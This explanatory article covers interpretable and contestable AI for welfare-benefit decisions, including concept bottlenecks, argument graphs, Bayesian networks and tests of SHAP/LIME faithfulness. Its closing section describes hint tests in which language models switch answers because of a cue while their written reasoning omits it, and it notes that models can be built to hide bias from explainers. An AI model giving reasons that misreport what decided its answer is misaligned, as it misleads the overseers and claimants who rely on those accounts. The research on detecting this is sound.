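x → g(x) = concepts → f(g(x)) = decision

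Here g could be a neural network that reads bank statements and f could be the scorecard. When g marks income as "yes", the total is −1. If a caseworker sees that the payment was a loan repayment, she can correct the error without knowing how g works. She changes income to "no", leaves the other concepts as they are, and runs f again, which gives a total of 4.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave this design its current form, though earlier researchers had used similar models. Developers need training examples labelled with both the concepts and the right decision, and can then train the two parts in three ways:

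- **Independent:** f learns from the true concepts and g learns separately to predict them.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including its mistakes.
- **Joint:** both learn together, minimising the error in the decision plus λ times the error in the concepts. A small λ lets g bend the concepts if that improves the decision.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis in knee x-rays, using 36,369 examples and ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joints. The second was identifying 200 species of bird in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. They compared the results with a standard network that did not use the concepts.

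| Model | Typical error in x-ray grade (scale 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using the concepts did not make predictions less accurate on the x-rays, where doctors already use those concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points.

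Replacing just two of the ten x-ray concepts with their true values cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did slightly worse than the others when no concepts were replaced, but best when all ten were, because its second part had learned from true concepts. A program, rather than a radiologist, made the corrections using the recorded labels, so the experiment shows only what happens when corrections agree with those labels, and a hurried caseworker may do worse.

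Corrections can also make predictions worse. When the researchers trained a joint x-ray model with λ at only 0.01, its concepts matched their names less closely, and entering the true values slightly increased the error. A field labelled "income" may also hold other information, a problem known as leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the way developers train these models. An agency should therefore test whether corrections improve decisions before letting staff make them.

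The agency could instead keep its ordinary network and look for the concepts inside it afterwards. Koh and colleagues tried this with probes, small models that predict a concept from a network's internal values. On the bird images, the probes got 9 per cent of concepts wrong, compared with 3 per cent for the bottleneck models. Probes also don't let the caseworker correct a concept, because it is unclear how to change the network's representation of one concept without disturbing others.

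Some newer designs use ordinary language to reduce the work of labelling concepts. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system that turns a picture into a written caption and then classifies the caption. In *Chat-CBM* (2025), a language model makes the decision from the concepts, so a user can add or remove a concept or give advice in words. This gives the caseworker more ways to object. But in Koh's design, the step from concepts to decision was readable when it was a simple formula, and using a language model instead makes that step opaque again.

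*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes another way to keep the last step readable, in which the system predicts each case from a weighted average of past cases. The agency could show the claimant's caseworker which past claims counted most towards the refusal and how much weight each had. An opaque network still determines which claims are treated as similar, so the caseworker would have to judge whether they really are.

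### Language models with a concept layer

A language model needs far more than ten concepts. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a bottleneck may discard information that its concepts do not cover. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that developers should still treat concepts as a basic design choice, like the way a model splits up text, instead of looking for them after training.

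The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. To get a list of concepts, the company had a language model tag millions of passages, then grouped the nearly 14 million different tags by meaning into 33,732 named concepts. Steerling also learns roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts of its own.

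Like other language models, Steerling turns the text into a long list of numbers before it scores each possible next piece of text. It then splits those numbers into three parts: named concepts, unnamed concepts, and a residual for whatever is left. The final scoring step only multiplies and adds, so the score for any word y is exactly the sum of three contributions:

score(y) = named(y) + unnamed(y) + residual(y)

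The named and unnamed parts are each a sum over individual concepts, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed. Suppose the word "refused" scores 6.0, of which named concepts contribute 2.4, unnamed concepts 2.8 and the residual 0.8. These amounts can be read directly, rather than estimated as they would be with LIME, because the model added them up to get the score.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts, named and unnamed combined, account for an average share of 0.876. In the invented example, the combined share is 0.87, but only 0.40 comes from named concepts. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the team kept the residual because a model trained without one lost too much ability.

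The names also vary in quality. In a test of 100 concepts, nine people saw only the words most strongly associated with each concept and tried to name it. They found a recognisable idea in 55 per cent of their responses and nothing coherent in 17 per cent. But when people compared names for the same words, they rated the company's names about as highly as those written by humans.

Users can also strengthen or weaken a concept while the model is writing. At first, roughly a third of concepts never became active, however strongly the team boosted them, and the text became less fluent. Extra training made the chosen concept more present and the text more fluent, but the combined score was only about the same as the earlier version had achieved when the researchers simply put the concept in the prompt.

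In the benefit case, the kind of concept matters more than these scores. Most of Steerling's named concepts are topics. An active "household income" concept would mean that the text concerned income, not that the model had classified the sister's payment as income. Turning the concept down might make the model write less about money, but it would not correct the mistake. Koh's design lets a caseworker change a specific finding, which Steerling's current concepts mostly do not allow.

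### When a readable model is too large to read

Critics can reasonably say that models stop being readable as they grow. A scorecard is easy to check with three items but not with 3,000. No small model can hold a conversation or summarise a medical file.

Rudin replies that a large model can still give each person a short reason. For example, a system might refuse a claim if any one of several hundred conditions holds, such as "recorded income and no declaration" or "fewer than 12 months of contributions". The agency then only has to show the claimant one condition that applied to her. That condition justifies the refusal, but after she corrects the entry that triggered it, a second condition may still block her claim. An official reviewing the whole policy would also have to read all of the conditions.

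Rudin suggests defining "readable" differently for images. Bird experts explain an identification by pointing to the head or the throat, so she and her colleagues built a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of known examples and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks they started from. People can see which parts it matched, though not always why those parts scored as similar.

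The claims for Steerling, a language model, are more modest. Its developers promise exact contributions from a defined set of concepts, but say they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". The many layers that produce the concepts remain opaque. Steerling also scored below four of the six open models of similar size in their comparison, all trained with more computing power.

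However, many agencies do not need a language model to make the decision. They could use one to read the bank statement and fill in the income field, then use the scorecard to make the decision. A caseworker can check one field against one document much more easily than a score of 0.40. This works as long as the relevant facts fit into fields. If the case depends on whether the claimant's account of her sister's loan is believable, someone still has to judge that before the scorecard can give the right answer.

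## The case for deciding through explicit arguments or probabilities

Judging the claimant's account of the loan requires reading her bank statements, letters and explanation. A language model can read these, but if it also decides the claim, nobody can follow how it got from the documents to the refusal. Some researchers therefore want the language model to supply only the material for a decision, such as reasons for and against the claim or facts from the file, and a structure that people can inspect to turn that material into the decision.

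*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* presents this as an answer to Rudin, whose advice to use readable models assumed that organisations could still choose one. An agency that gets its evidence as free text cannot replace its language model with a decision tree, but it can avoid using the language model to make the final decision.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar argument and describes a system that responds to threats on a computer network. A separate component chose the response in under 100 milliseconds. The language model then wrote an account of it, which took 60 per cent of the 6.3 seconds needed for a typical case. The system needed evidence from at least two sources to reach a verdict, and a human had to approve anything irreversible. A component that takes over the decision from the language model may be opaque too, but people can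 read argument graphs and Bayesian networks.

### Which arguments survive an attack

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) reduces a dispute to a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. The calculation of which arguments are acceptable does not use their content.

In Dung's example, two people whose countries are at war quarrel over who is blocking peace talks. The first blames the second's government, because it does not recognise the first's government (argument A). The second replies that the first's government does not recognise the second's either (B). The first then calls the second's government terrorist, which would justify not recognising it (C). A and B attack each other, and C attacks B.

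Dung calls a set of arguments conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if the set attacks every argument that attacks it. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and all its members are acceptable with respect to it. B attacks A, but C attacks B and nothing attacks C, so A and C together are admissible, and the first speaker wins unless the second finds an answer to C.

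A program can work this out step by step. It first accepts every argument that nothing attacks, which here is only C. It then adds every argument that the accepted ones defend, here A, and repeats this step until there are no more to add. The accepted arguments form the grounded extension.

Sometimes this cautious procedure accepts no arguments. For example, Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which suggests that he was. The two arguments attack each other and no other argument defends either, so the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which can include one side of such a conflict. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger one. The Nixon example has two, with one argument in each.

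Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, recommend these methods for legal decisions but wrongly describe the preferred extension as the one with the most arguments. In their example, a driver with a green light hits a child who crossed on red. The child's side has five arguments and the driver's has four, so they conclude that the child wins.

The driver's four arguments are not admissible by Dung's definition, because they do not answer the points that the pedestrian was a child and that the driver was speeding. There are two preferred extensions. One contains the pedestrian's five arguments, including the conclusion that the driver was at fault. The other contains the two unanswered points and the driver's claims that the child ran out unpredictably and that he reacted as well as he could, but neither side's conclusion about fault. Prajescu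 and Confalonieri mention a better way to choose between the two, which is to require the driver to prove he was careful. If he cannot, his last argument falls and only the first extension remains. Counting arguments would instead favour whichever side filed more of them.

The benefit claim needs only two arguments. The first is that the claimant qualifies because of her contributions. The second, that she had income, attacks the first. Nothing attacks the second argument, so the agency refuses the claim. An argument that the payment was a loan repayment would attack the second and so defend the first. But this graph doesn't represent how convincing each argument is, so a clear payslip and an ambiguous bank transfer would count the same.

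### Adding support and strength

Later versions add links for support as well as attack, and give each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before other arguments are taken into account. A fixed rule then computes the final strengths. Čyras and colleagues survey several such frameworks. Much recent work with language models uses a rule called DF-QuAD. One example is *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024).

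DF-QuAD first combines the strengths v₁ to vₙ of the arguments on each side:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

A side with no arguments gets 0. The rule then compares the combined supporters, s, with the combined attackers, a, and adjusts the base score v₀:

- If a > s, the strength is v₀ − v₀(a − s).
- If s > a, the strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀)(s − a).
- If they are equal, the strength stays at v₀.

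The stronger side moves the argument's score towards 0 or 1, and the size of its lead determines how far. In a graph with several levels, the program starts with the arguments that nothing supports or attacks and works up to the claim.

Suppose the agency's graph looks like this:

| Argument | Role | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant is entitled to the benefit | Claim | 0.5 |
| She has 18 months of contributions | Supports the claim | 0.6 |
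| A payment on her bank statement looks like income | Attacks the claim | 0.8 |

The attacker's score exceeds the supporter's by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the claim's final score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the agency refuses the claim. The graph is an embedded explanation of how the scores lead to the decision. For example, if a caseworker lowered the attacker's score to 0.5, the claim's score would rise to 0.55 and the claim would pass.

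The choice of rule also affects who gets the benefit. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) describes DF-QuAD and an alternative called quadratic energy. Quadratic energy subtracts the sum of the attackers' scores from the sum of the supporters' scores to get z, then moves the base score towards 1 if z is positive, or 0 if it is negative, by z²/(1 + z²) of the remaining distance. Without residence, quadratic energy gives the claim about 0.48, so it also refuses the claim. If the graph includes her confirmed residence as a second supporter with a score of 0.4, the two rules disagree. Under DF-QuAD, the supporters combine to 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76, which is less than 0.8, so the claim gets 0.48 and fails. Under quadratic energy, z is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the claim gets about 0.52 and passes. The arguments and scores are the same under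 both rules, and anyone can check the calculations, but that does not tell the agency which rule to use.

Repetition can also change the result. If the graph included the contributions argument twice in different words, each with a score of 0.6, DF-QuAD would combine the scores to 0.84 and approve the claim at 0.52. The rule counts every argument as a separate reason, so someone has to check that no argument repeats another.

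### Argumentative language models

Experts could write these graphs by hand, but Freedman and colleagues have a language model write them as part of a three-stage process they call argumentative language models.

In the first, the model writes a short argument supporting the claim and, in response to a separate prompt, one attacking it. It may decline if it finds no convincing argument. The smallest graph has the claim, one supporting argument and one attacking argument. The model can repeat the process for each of those two arguments, which brings the total to seven, including the claim.

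In the second stage, the model scores each argument by giving, as a percentage, its confidence that the argument makes a compelling case for or against the statement above it. The prompt gives the model the role of an analyst and encourages moderate scores when it is unsure. The claim itself gets either a neutral 0.5 or a score from the model.

In the third stage, DF-QuAD computes the strength of the claim without using the language model, and the system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5. The same graph always gives the same answer. Freedman and colleagues regard the graph as a faithful explanation of that answer, like the rules of a decision tree. This does not establish whether the arguments also reflect what happened inside the language model.

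The claim's base score can change the decision without any argument in the graph explaining why. In the benefit case, a neutral 0.5 led to a refusal at 0.40. If the language model had given the claim 0.7, the same two arguments would have produced 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the agency would have approved the benefit. Freedman and colleagues' own illustration has the same problem. For the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, the supporter scored 0.85, the attacker 0.70 and the final claim 0.75. The formula would have given only 0.575 from a neutral start, so the model must have scored the claim at about 0.71 before any argument counted. Letting the model score the claim usually made the system more accurate in their tests, but it also brings an unexplained judgement back into the decision.

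*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a working prototype of the method that displays the graph and lets users change scores or add arguments. The graph stops two levels below the claim to avoid overwhelming people. But each argument can have up to four supporting and four attacking arguments, so the largest graph could still contain 73 arguments.

The method also generates new arguments for every case, so two claimants with the same facts could face different ones. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes a system, ArgEval, that avoids this by building the graphs once. A language model read four clinical guidelines on an aggressive brain tumour and built a graph for each of nine treatments. Every argument for or against a treatment has a condition. For example, one argument against surgery applies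 if the tumour involves certain critical areas of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of general fitness. For each new patient, the language model only extracts the facts. A program then removes the arguments whose conditions do not hold and calculates the strength of each recommendation from the rest.

A benefit agency could do the same with its regulations. It could review the arguments and their scores before using them, and would then apply the same ones to every claimant. The language model would still have to read the bank statement correctly.

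### Glassbox: probabilities set in advance

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Manuele Leonelli proposes Glassbox, a design in which a Bayesian network makes the decision. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. An arrow from employment to income means that the probability of having income depends on whether the person has a job. When there is new evidence about one variable, the network updates the probabilities of the others.

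Experts, lawyers or auditors would choose the variables, arrows and starting probabilities before the system handled any claims, and set rules for changing them. In Leonelli's benefits example, arrows run from employment status, income, residence and contributions to eligibility, and from employment status to income.

A language model reads the file and proposes a value for each variable. The network then checks whether the values make sense together. Suppose that, according to its tables, 80 per cent of applicants are unemployed and 5 per cent of unemployed applicants have a regular income. Only 4 per cent of all applicants should then be both unemployed and have a regular income, so if a file seems to show this combination, the system asks the language model a narrower question about the doubtful variable. Once the values are consistent, the network calculates the probability of eligibility,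 and a language model puts the result into words. The system stores each step for later review or appeal.

Leonelli illustrates this with an applicant who, like the claimant here, has 18 months of contributions:

| Variable | What the language model found | Network's check | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Unemployed, high confidence | Consistent | 0.91 |
| Income | Unclear, low confidence | Flagged | Asked again |
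| Residence | Confirmed | Consistent | 0.97 |
| Contributions | 18 months confirmed | Consistent | 0.88 |
| Income, second reading | Not received | Consistent | 0.83 |
| Eligibility | – | Calculated | 0.87 |

Weak signs of a regular income in the first reading had conflicted with unemployment. The second question was mainly about evidence such as bank statements and employer references, and the conflict disappeared. An applicant who disagreed with the result could challenge the evidence behind a single row, such as the one for contributions.

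The claimant's bank payment might trigger the same check. If the language model identified the payment as a loan repayment on the second reading, the network could classify her as eligible. If the model still labeled it as income, the conflict would remain. Leonelli suggests that a conflict like this may mean the network lacks a variable, in this case perhaps one for repaid loans.

However, if the system keeps asking until the answers look typical, this check may lead the language model to drop a correct but unusual reading. Some unemployed people, for example, have a regular income from renting out a room. Leonelli acknowledges that nobody has worked out when the questioning should stop. It might never end under a strict test, but a loose test would let contradictions through.

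The trace's final probability of eligibility, 0.87, is too high if an applicant must meet all four conditions. The probability of meeting all four cannot be higher than that of the least certain condition, 0.83, and would be only about 0.64 if the conditions were independent. Either the network weighs the conditions against each other instead of requiring them all, or the numbers are only illustrative. Leonelli gives no probability tables that would show which. The difference would matter to a real agency, because a statute that requires residence does not let a long contribution record make up for living abroad.

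Leonelli has not built or tested Glassbox, and the applicant is hypothetical. He describes turning language into variables as an unsolved problem, since the same phrase can point to different variables in different files, and proposes entering the language model's readings as uncertain evidence rather than as facts. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a related system that has been built, in which a language model generates the relevant factors and explicit Bayesian inference combines them. This system also keeps an audit trail, but its language model helps decide what counts, a decision Glassbox reserves for people. *ANCHOR* recommends using its system only to support decisions, with human oversight.

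### The fit with legal reasoning

Supporters of both designs often appeal to how law works. *PYTHEN* (2026), which presents a programming framework for legal rules, points out that a legal conclusion is always provisional because new evidence or a better argument can defeat it. An attack link in an argument graph represents this kind of defeat directly. The graph can include an objection first raised in this claim, while a scorecard can only cover objections its designers anticipated.

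Laws also contain exceptions to exceptions. A benefit rule might say that payments from relatives count as income, except for repaid loans, unless the loan was never put in writing. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that leading language models fail on chains like this when they apply legislation directly. In its alternative, a language model writes the rules in a formal language and a separate program applies them. This supports taking the decision away from the language model, but it doesn't support argument graphs in particular, because the program uses ordinary logical constraints.

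Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, add that people need to see the reasoning in order to object to it. Their example is a bank that lends only to people in continuous employment and treats any career break as an interruption. A rejected applicant would learn from an attribution that her career breaks counted against her. If she saw the rules, she would learn how the bank defines continuous employment and could object that the definition penalises people who take parental leave. This is a good argument against relying on attributions but a weaker one for argument graphs, because a plain list of rules would have helped her just as much.

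Legal disputes also depend on who bears the burden of proof. Prajescu and Confalonieri count this among the reasons to use argumentation, but a graph with numbers can hide that burden in its rule for accepting claims. Freedman and colleagues accept a claim only if its strength is above 0.5, while Han and colleagues also accept exactly 0.5. If neither side has any arguments, a claim with a neutral base score stays at 0.5, so the first system would refuse the benefit and the second would grant it. An agency would have to base its choice of rule on the law, not on the software's default setting.

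Some frameworks also label each argument with the value it serves, and an attack fails if the court ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Prajescu and Confalonieri apply this to a customer who wants his bank to refund an unauthorised payment, where some arguments serve customer protection and others serve fairness. A benefit agency might have to rank quick help for people in need against protecting public money. Writing the ranking down lets people debate it, though they may still disagree.

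Weighing arguments works poorly for strict requirements, as it did in Leonelli's trace. If a claimant did not live in the country, a language model might give that argument against the claim a score of 0.9. Two supporting arguments with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 combine to 0.92 under DF-QuAD, so a claim with a neutral base score would pass even though the law rules it out. The agency would need to check such requirements separately and use the graph only where the law calls for judgement, such as whether to believe that the payment was a loan.

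### Who builds the structure, and who corrects it

All of these designs need someone to decide what belongs in the structure. Leonelli would have experts do it, but that is slow and expensive, and experts disagree. An agency could instead learn the network from past decisions, but the network would then reproduce the agency's habits, including its mistakes, even where the law might require something else. If caseworkers had routinely treated transfers between relatives as income, a network trained on their decisions would do the same.

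Having a language model build the structure takes less work, but the results vary. In tests of ArgEval, between 44 and 88 per cent of recommendations matched the expected answers, depending on the language model and how it built the graphs. Dejl, Williams and Toni attribute much of this variation to the way a flaw in a general graph affects every later case. Han and colleagues found that existing ways of adding argumentation to language models do not consistently improve their decisions. Leofante and colleagues, who strongly favour the approach, accept that combining the existing parts into complete systems will take considerable engineering.

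A wrong structure is also hard to notice from its records. Suppose parliament raised the minimum from 12 months of contributions to 24, and nobody updated the network. Every record would still show a confirmed contribution period, a consistent set of values and a precise probability. An auditor who compared the records with the network would find no errors. Leonelli warns that such reasoning can be "internally coherent but normatively wrong", and that its orderly appearance may give it more authority than a language model's bare answer.

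He also argues that an explicit structure makes these mistakes easier to correct. A lawyer who compared the network with the new statute could find the outdated minimum without studying a single claim, which would be much harder with a neural network. The agency would have to assign someone to make that comparison whenever the law changed and give them the authority to change the network. It would also have to find the people it had already paid or refused under the old rule.

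## Does the explanation report what decided the case?

A Bayesian network with an outdated minimum would decide some claims wrongly, but its records would still have fidelity because they would accurately describe its calculation. With an opaque model, nobody has the true explanation to compare with the one given. Researchers therefore change something the explanation presents as important, rerun the model and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

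### Deleting the inputs that an attribution ranks highest

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, ran this check on six models that predict whether a shipment of medical supplies travelled by air or by land or sea. Their data covered 5,964 shipments with 47 inputs each. When they replaced the five inputs that SHAP ranked highest with average values, the predicted probability changed by 18.3 percentage points on average, and 22.5 per cent of predictions flipped. Replacing five random inputs changed the probability by 4.7 points and flipped 5.2 per cent of predictions. Replacing LIME's top five changed the probability almost as much as replacing SHAP's, by 16.3 points.

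Most of the inputs were yes-or-no facts, such as whether the shipment went to Zambia, so the models might have been reacting to impossible values, such as an average of 0.07. Balfaqih and Arief therefore repeated the test with values drawn from real shipments, and the gap remained: 19.3 points for SHAP and 17.9 for LIME, against 5.9 for random inputs. This is good evidence that attributions pick out inputs the model uses.

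But an attribution can pass this test just by finding a group of influential inputs. The claimant's attributions also rank and weight the inputs, with the payment first at 3.5 times the weight of her contributions. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested the order and size of attributions as well, using models that predict house prices and wine ratings. They shifted one input at a time by a fixed amount and compared the effect on the prediction with the attribution.

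| Result | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match between the order of the attributions and the order of the effects (1 is perfect, 0 is none) | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Cases where the top input did not have a larger effect than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Supposedly irrelevant inputs that still mattered | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Cases where the top two attributions were out of proportion to their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

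Random attributions would have scored about zero in the first row, so both methods captured something real. The order of the attributions was much less reliable for wine, where eleven chemical measurements overlap, and their sizes were often wrong even when the order was right.

A defender of SHAP can fairly reply that it was never meant to predict the effect of a small shift. That does not help the agency much, because a claimant who reads "−0.35" next to the payment will probably take it as a prediction of what would happen if the payment changed.

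SHAP did worse on the internals of a language model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP's scores for 116 internal features with the effect of adjusting each feature while the model runs. The correlation for importance was only 0.26 to 0.28, and there was no significant match on whether a feature pushed the output up or down. Because of an error in direction, a claimant could receive a refusal letter saying that her contributions had counted against her when they had helped her.

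### Running the same explainer twice

LIME creates its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. *S-LIME* (2021) shows this on a model trained on breast cancer data. LIME listed the five most important inputs in each of 100 runs on one patient, but only three inputs appeared consistently. The paper's remedy is to add copies until the choice of inputs stabilizes.

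SHAP has a similar problem when it fills in missing inputs from a random sample of past cases. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on the same model and case, with a new sample of 100 past cases each time. For one neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the top-ranked input differed in 42.9 per cent of pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the same input ranked first in 96 to 97 per cent of runs. In one example, two runs for the same refused loan applicant shared none of their top three inputs, even though the model refused the loan with high confidence.

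A better way of choosing the sample reduced the 42.9 per cent to 32.0. Summarising the past cases as a few typical ones made the runs agree much more closely, but their top three inputs then often differed from those that SHAP found using all the past cases. An agency that wanted consistent letters could easily choose this option and send letters that repeat the same errors about its model. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how much the explanation varies over several runs.

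*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli's case for Glassbox, argues that instability is a structural result of approximating a complex function with a simpler one, and that nobody can correct it. This is too strong for the variation between runs, which comes from sampling. With only three inputs and a fixed set of past claims, the agency can calculate the claimant's attributions exactly and get the same numbers every time.

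Leonelli's argument applies better to another kind of instability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, compared explanations for almost identical inputs. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear model, but their explanations for a small neural network varied considerably from one input to the next. Taking more samples may not fix this. The variation is not always an error, because if the network treats two almost identical claims differently, faithful explanations of them must differ too.

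### When two methods disagree

An agency that checks one explainer against another may find that they disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these tools, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. LIME and SHAP did agree closely on photographs, where both ranked whole patches of the image.

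Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the answers, practitioners either used a personal rule of thumb, such as favouring a particular method, or did not know how to choose.

Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. Suppose one method compares the claimant with someone who has made no contributions, and another compares her with the average claimant, who has 30 months of contributions. Her 18 months count in her favour in the first comparison and against her in the second. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disputes between methods to unstated choices like this one. They argue that depending on a point of comparison is a fault only if the user hides the choice or presents the result as the only possible answer.

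This helps separate bad methods from bad use. If an explainer identifies the wrong input because it drew too few samples, the method has failed. An agency misuses a sound calculation if it writes "your contributions counted against you" without adding "compared with the average claimant". So does an official who treats an attribution as advice on what to change, or as evidence that the payment really was income.

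Developers can also try to remove the disagreement by training the network so that different explainers agree about it more often, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes. That could make the network easier to explain, but two methods can agree on the same mistake, so the agency would still have to test the explanations by changing inputs. Agreement is even less reassuring if the vendor wants to hide a bias, because developers can build a biased model so that LIME and SHAP miss the bias, as *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) notes.

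### Two proofs about the limits of attributions

Some of these problems would remain even with perfect calculation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, which adds up how steeply the score changes along a path from a reference case to the real one. Both methods are "complete", meaning that their attributions add up to the difference between the score and its baseline.

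A claimant may not be able to tell from an attribution whether increasing an input would raise or lower her score. Suppose a model's score depends only on months of contributions. The claimant gets 0.40, and the average over past claims is 0.60. The single attribution has to account for the whole difference, so it is −0.20. An extra month could raise her score in one such model and lower it in another. As long as both models give her 0.40 and average 0.60, she gets the same attribution from each and cannot tell from it which model she faces.

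The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose someone uses an attribution to judge whether a model behaves in a certain way near a case, for example whether raising an input would raise the score. Sensitivity is how reliably they say yes when the answer is yes, and specificity is how reliably they say no when it is no. For the models they are most likely to get wrong,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

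Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1, so the attribution adds nothing.

This result describes the worst case among all the models a flexible network could represent, and attributions might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on eight standard datasets and used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images.

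The result is compatible with the freight study, where SHAP clearly beat random choice, because the two studies addressed different questions. Balfaqih and Arief asked which inputs matter when someone replaces them altogether, while Bilodeau and colleagues asked what happens when an input moves a little from its present value. An agency can use SHAP for the first purpose and still be wrong to tell a claimant, based on it, that a few more months would help.

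Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model to answer it. For a model whose output cannot change too steeply, they estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to find out whether any of ten inputs has a noticeable effect when it changes slightly. Checking a single counterfactual, such as a relabelled payment, takes only one run.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a different limit and checked the proof by computer. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, such as months of contributions and the total amount paid in, a ranking of the inputs cannot be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every pair) at once. If the network is trained twice from different random starting points, one version may rely more on the months and the other more on the amount. A faithful ranking would then put the months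 first for one version and the amount first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can therefore be faithful and stable only if it leaves the two inputs unranked, which makes it incomplete.

They found this instability in the rankings for 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the attributions, which makes reversals rare but produces ties between inputs that carry the same information. The average suits a researcher who wants to know what generally predicts eligibility, but it suits the claimant badly because her refusal came from one particular network. If the ranking changes when the agency retrains that network, it may be correctly reflecting a change in how the network decides.

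(Caraker and colleagues also describe the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both properties, and the theorem is about what people cannot learn from methods that do.)

It is unclear how much of the difference between models is real. The six models in the freight study differed in accuracy by at most four percentage points, but the top-five lists of two models had an average overlap of only 0.44, where 1 means identical lists. Balfaqih and Arief conclude that the models do rely on different inputs, because the deletion test worked for each of them. Spieker and colleagues took pairs of models for which SHAP ranked different inputs first, and tested whether each model was more sensitive to its own top input than the other model was. In 66 to 76 per cent of these comparisons it was not, so they suspect that the explainer often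 creates the difference. Their test is more direct, but SHAP ranked different inputs first in only about one comparison in ten, and they used just two fairly simple datasets.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

Language models can explain themselves in words, which makes their explanations more persuasive and harder to check. We have the least grounds for believing that an explanation is faithful when the model writes it after its answer. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* reports an example from Boris Babic of the University of Toronto. A judge denies a prisoner parole, and the court clerk gives as the reason that the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. The prisoner may well have worn one, but the clerk worked backwards from the result. Babic meant this as a criticism of LIME, but it applies better to a language model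 that writes its reasons afterwards. LIME at least tests the model on altered cases, while neither the clerk nor the language model tests the reasons they give.

A language model's written reasoning comes before its answer and can affect it. But as Freedman and colleagues point out, nothing in how a language model produces text guarantees that the answer follows from that reasoning.

Researchers often check this with a hint test:

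1. They give the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a cue added, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. If the model switches to B, they read its reasoning to see whether it mentions the cue.

The agency could add a note to old files saying that a supervisor expects a refusal. If 200 claims switched from approval to refusal and the reasoning mentioned the note in 60 of them, the disclosure rate would be 30 per cent. The other 140 refusals would come with reasons about contributions and bank payments, and a claimant who answered all of them might still lose.

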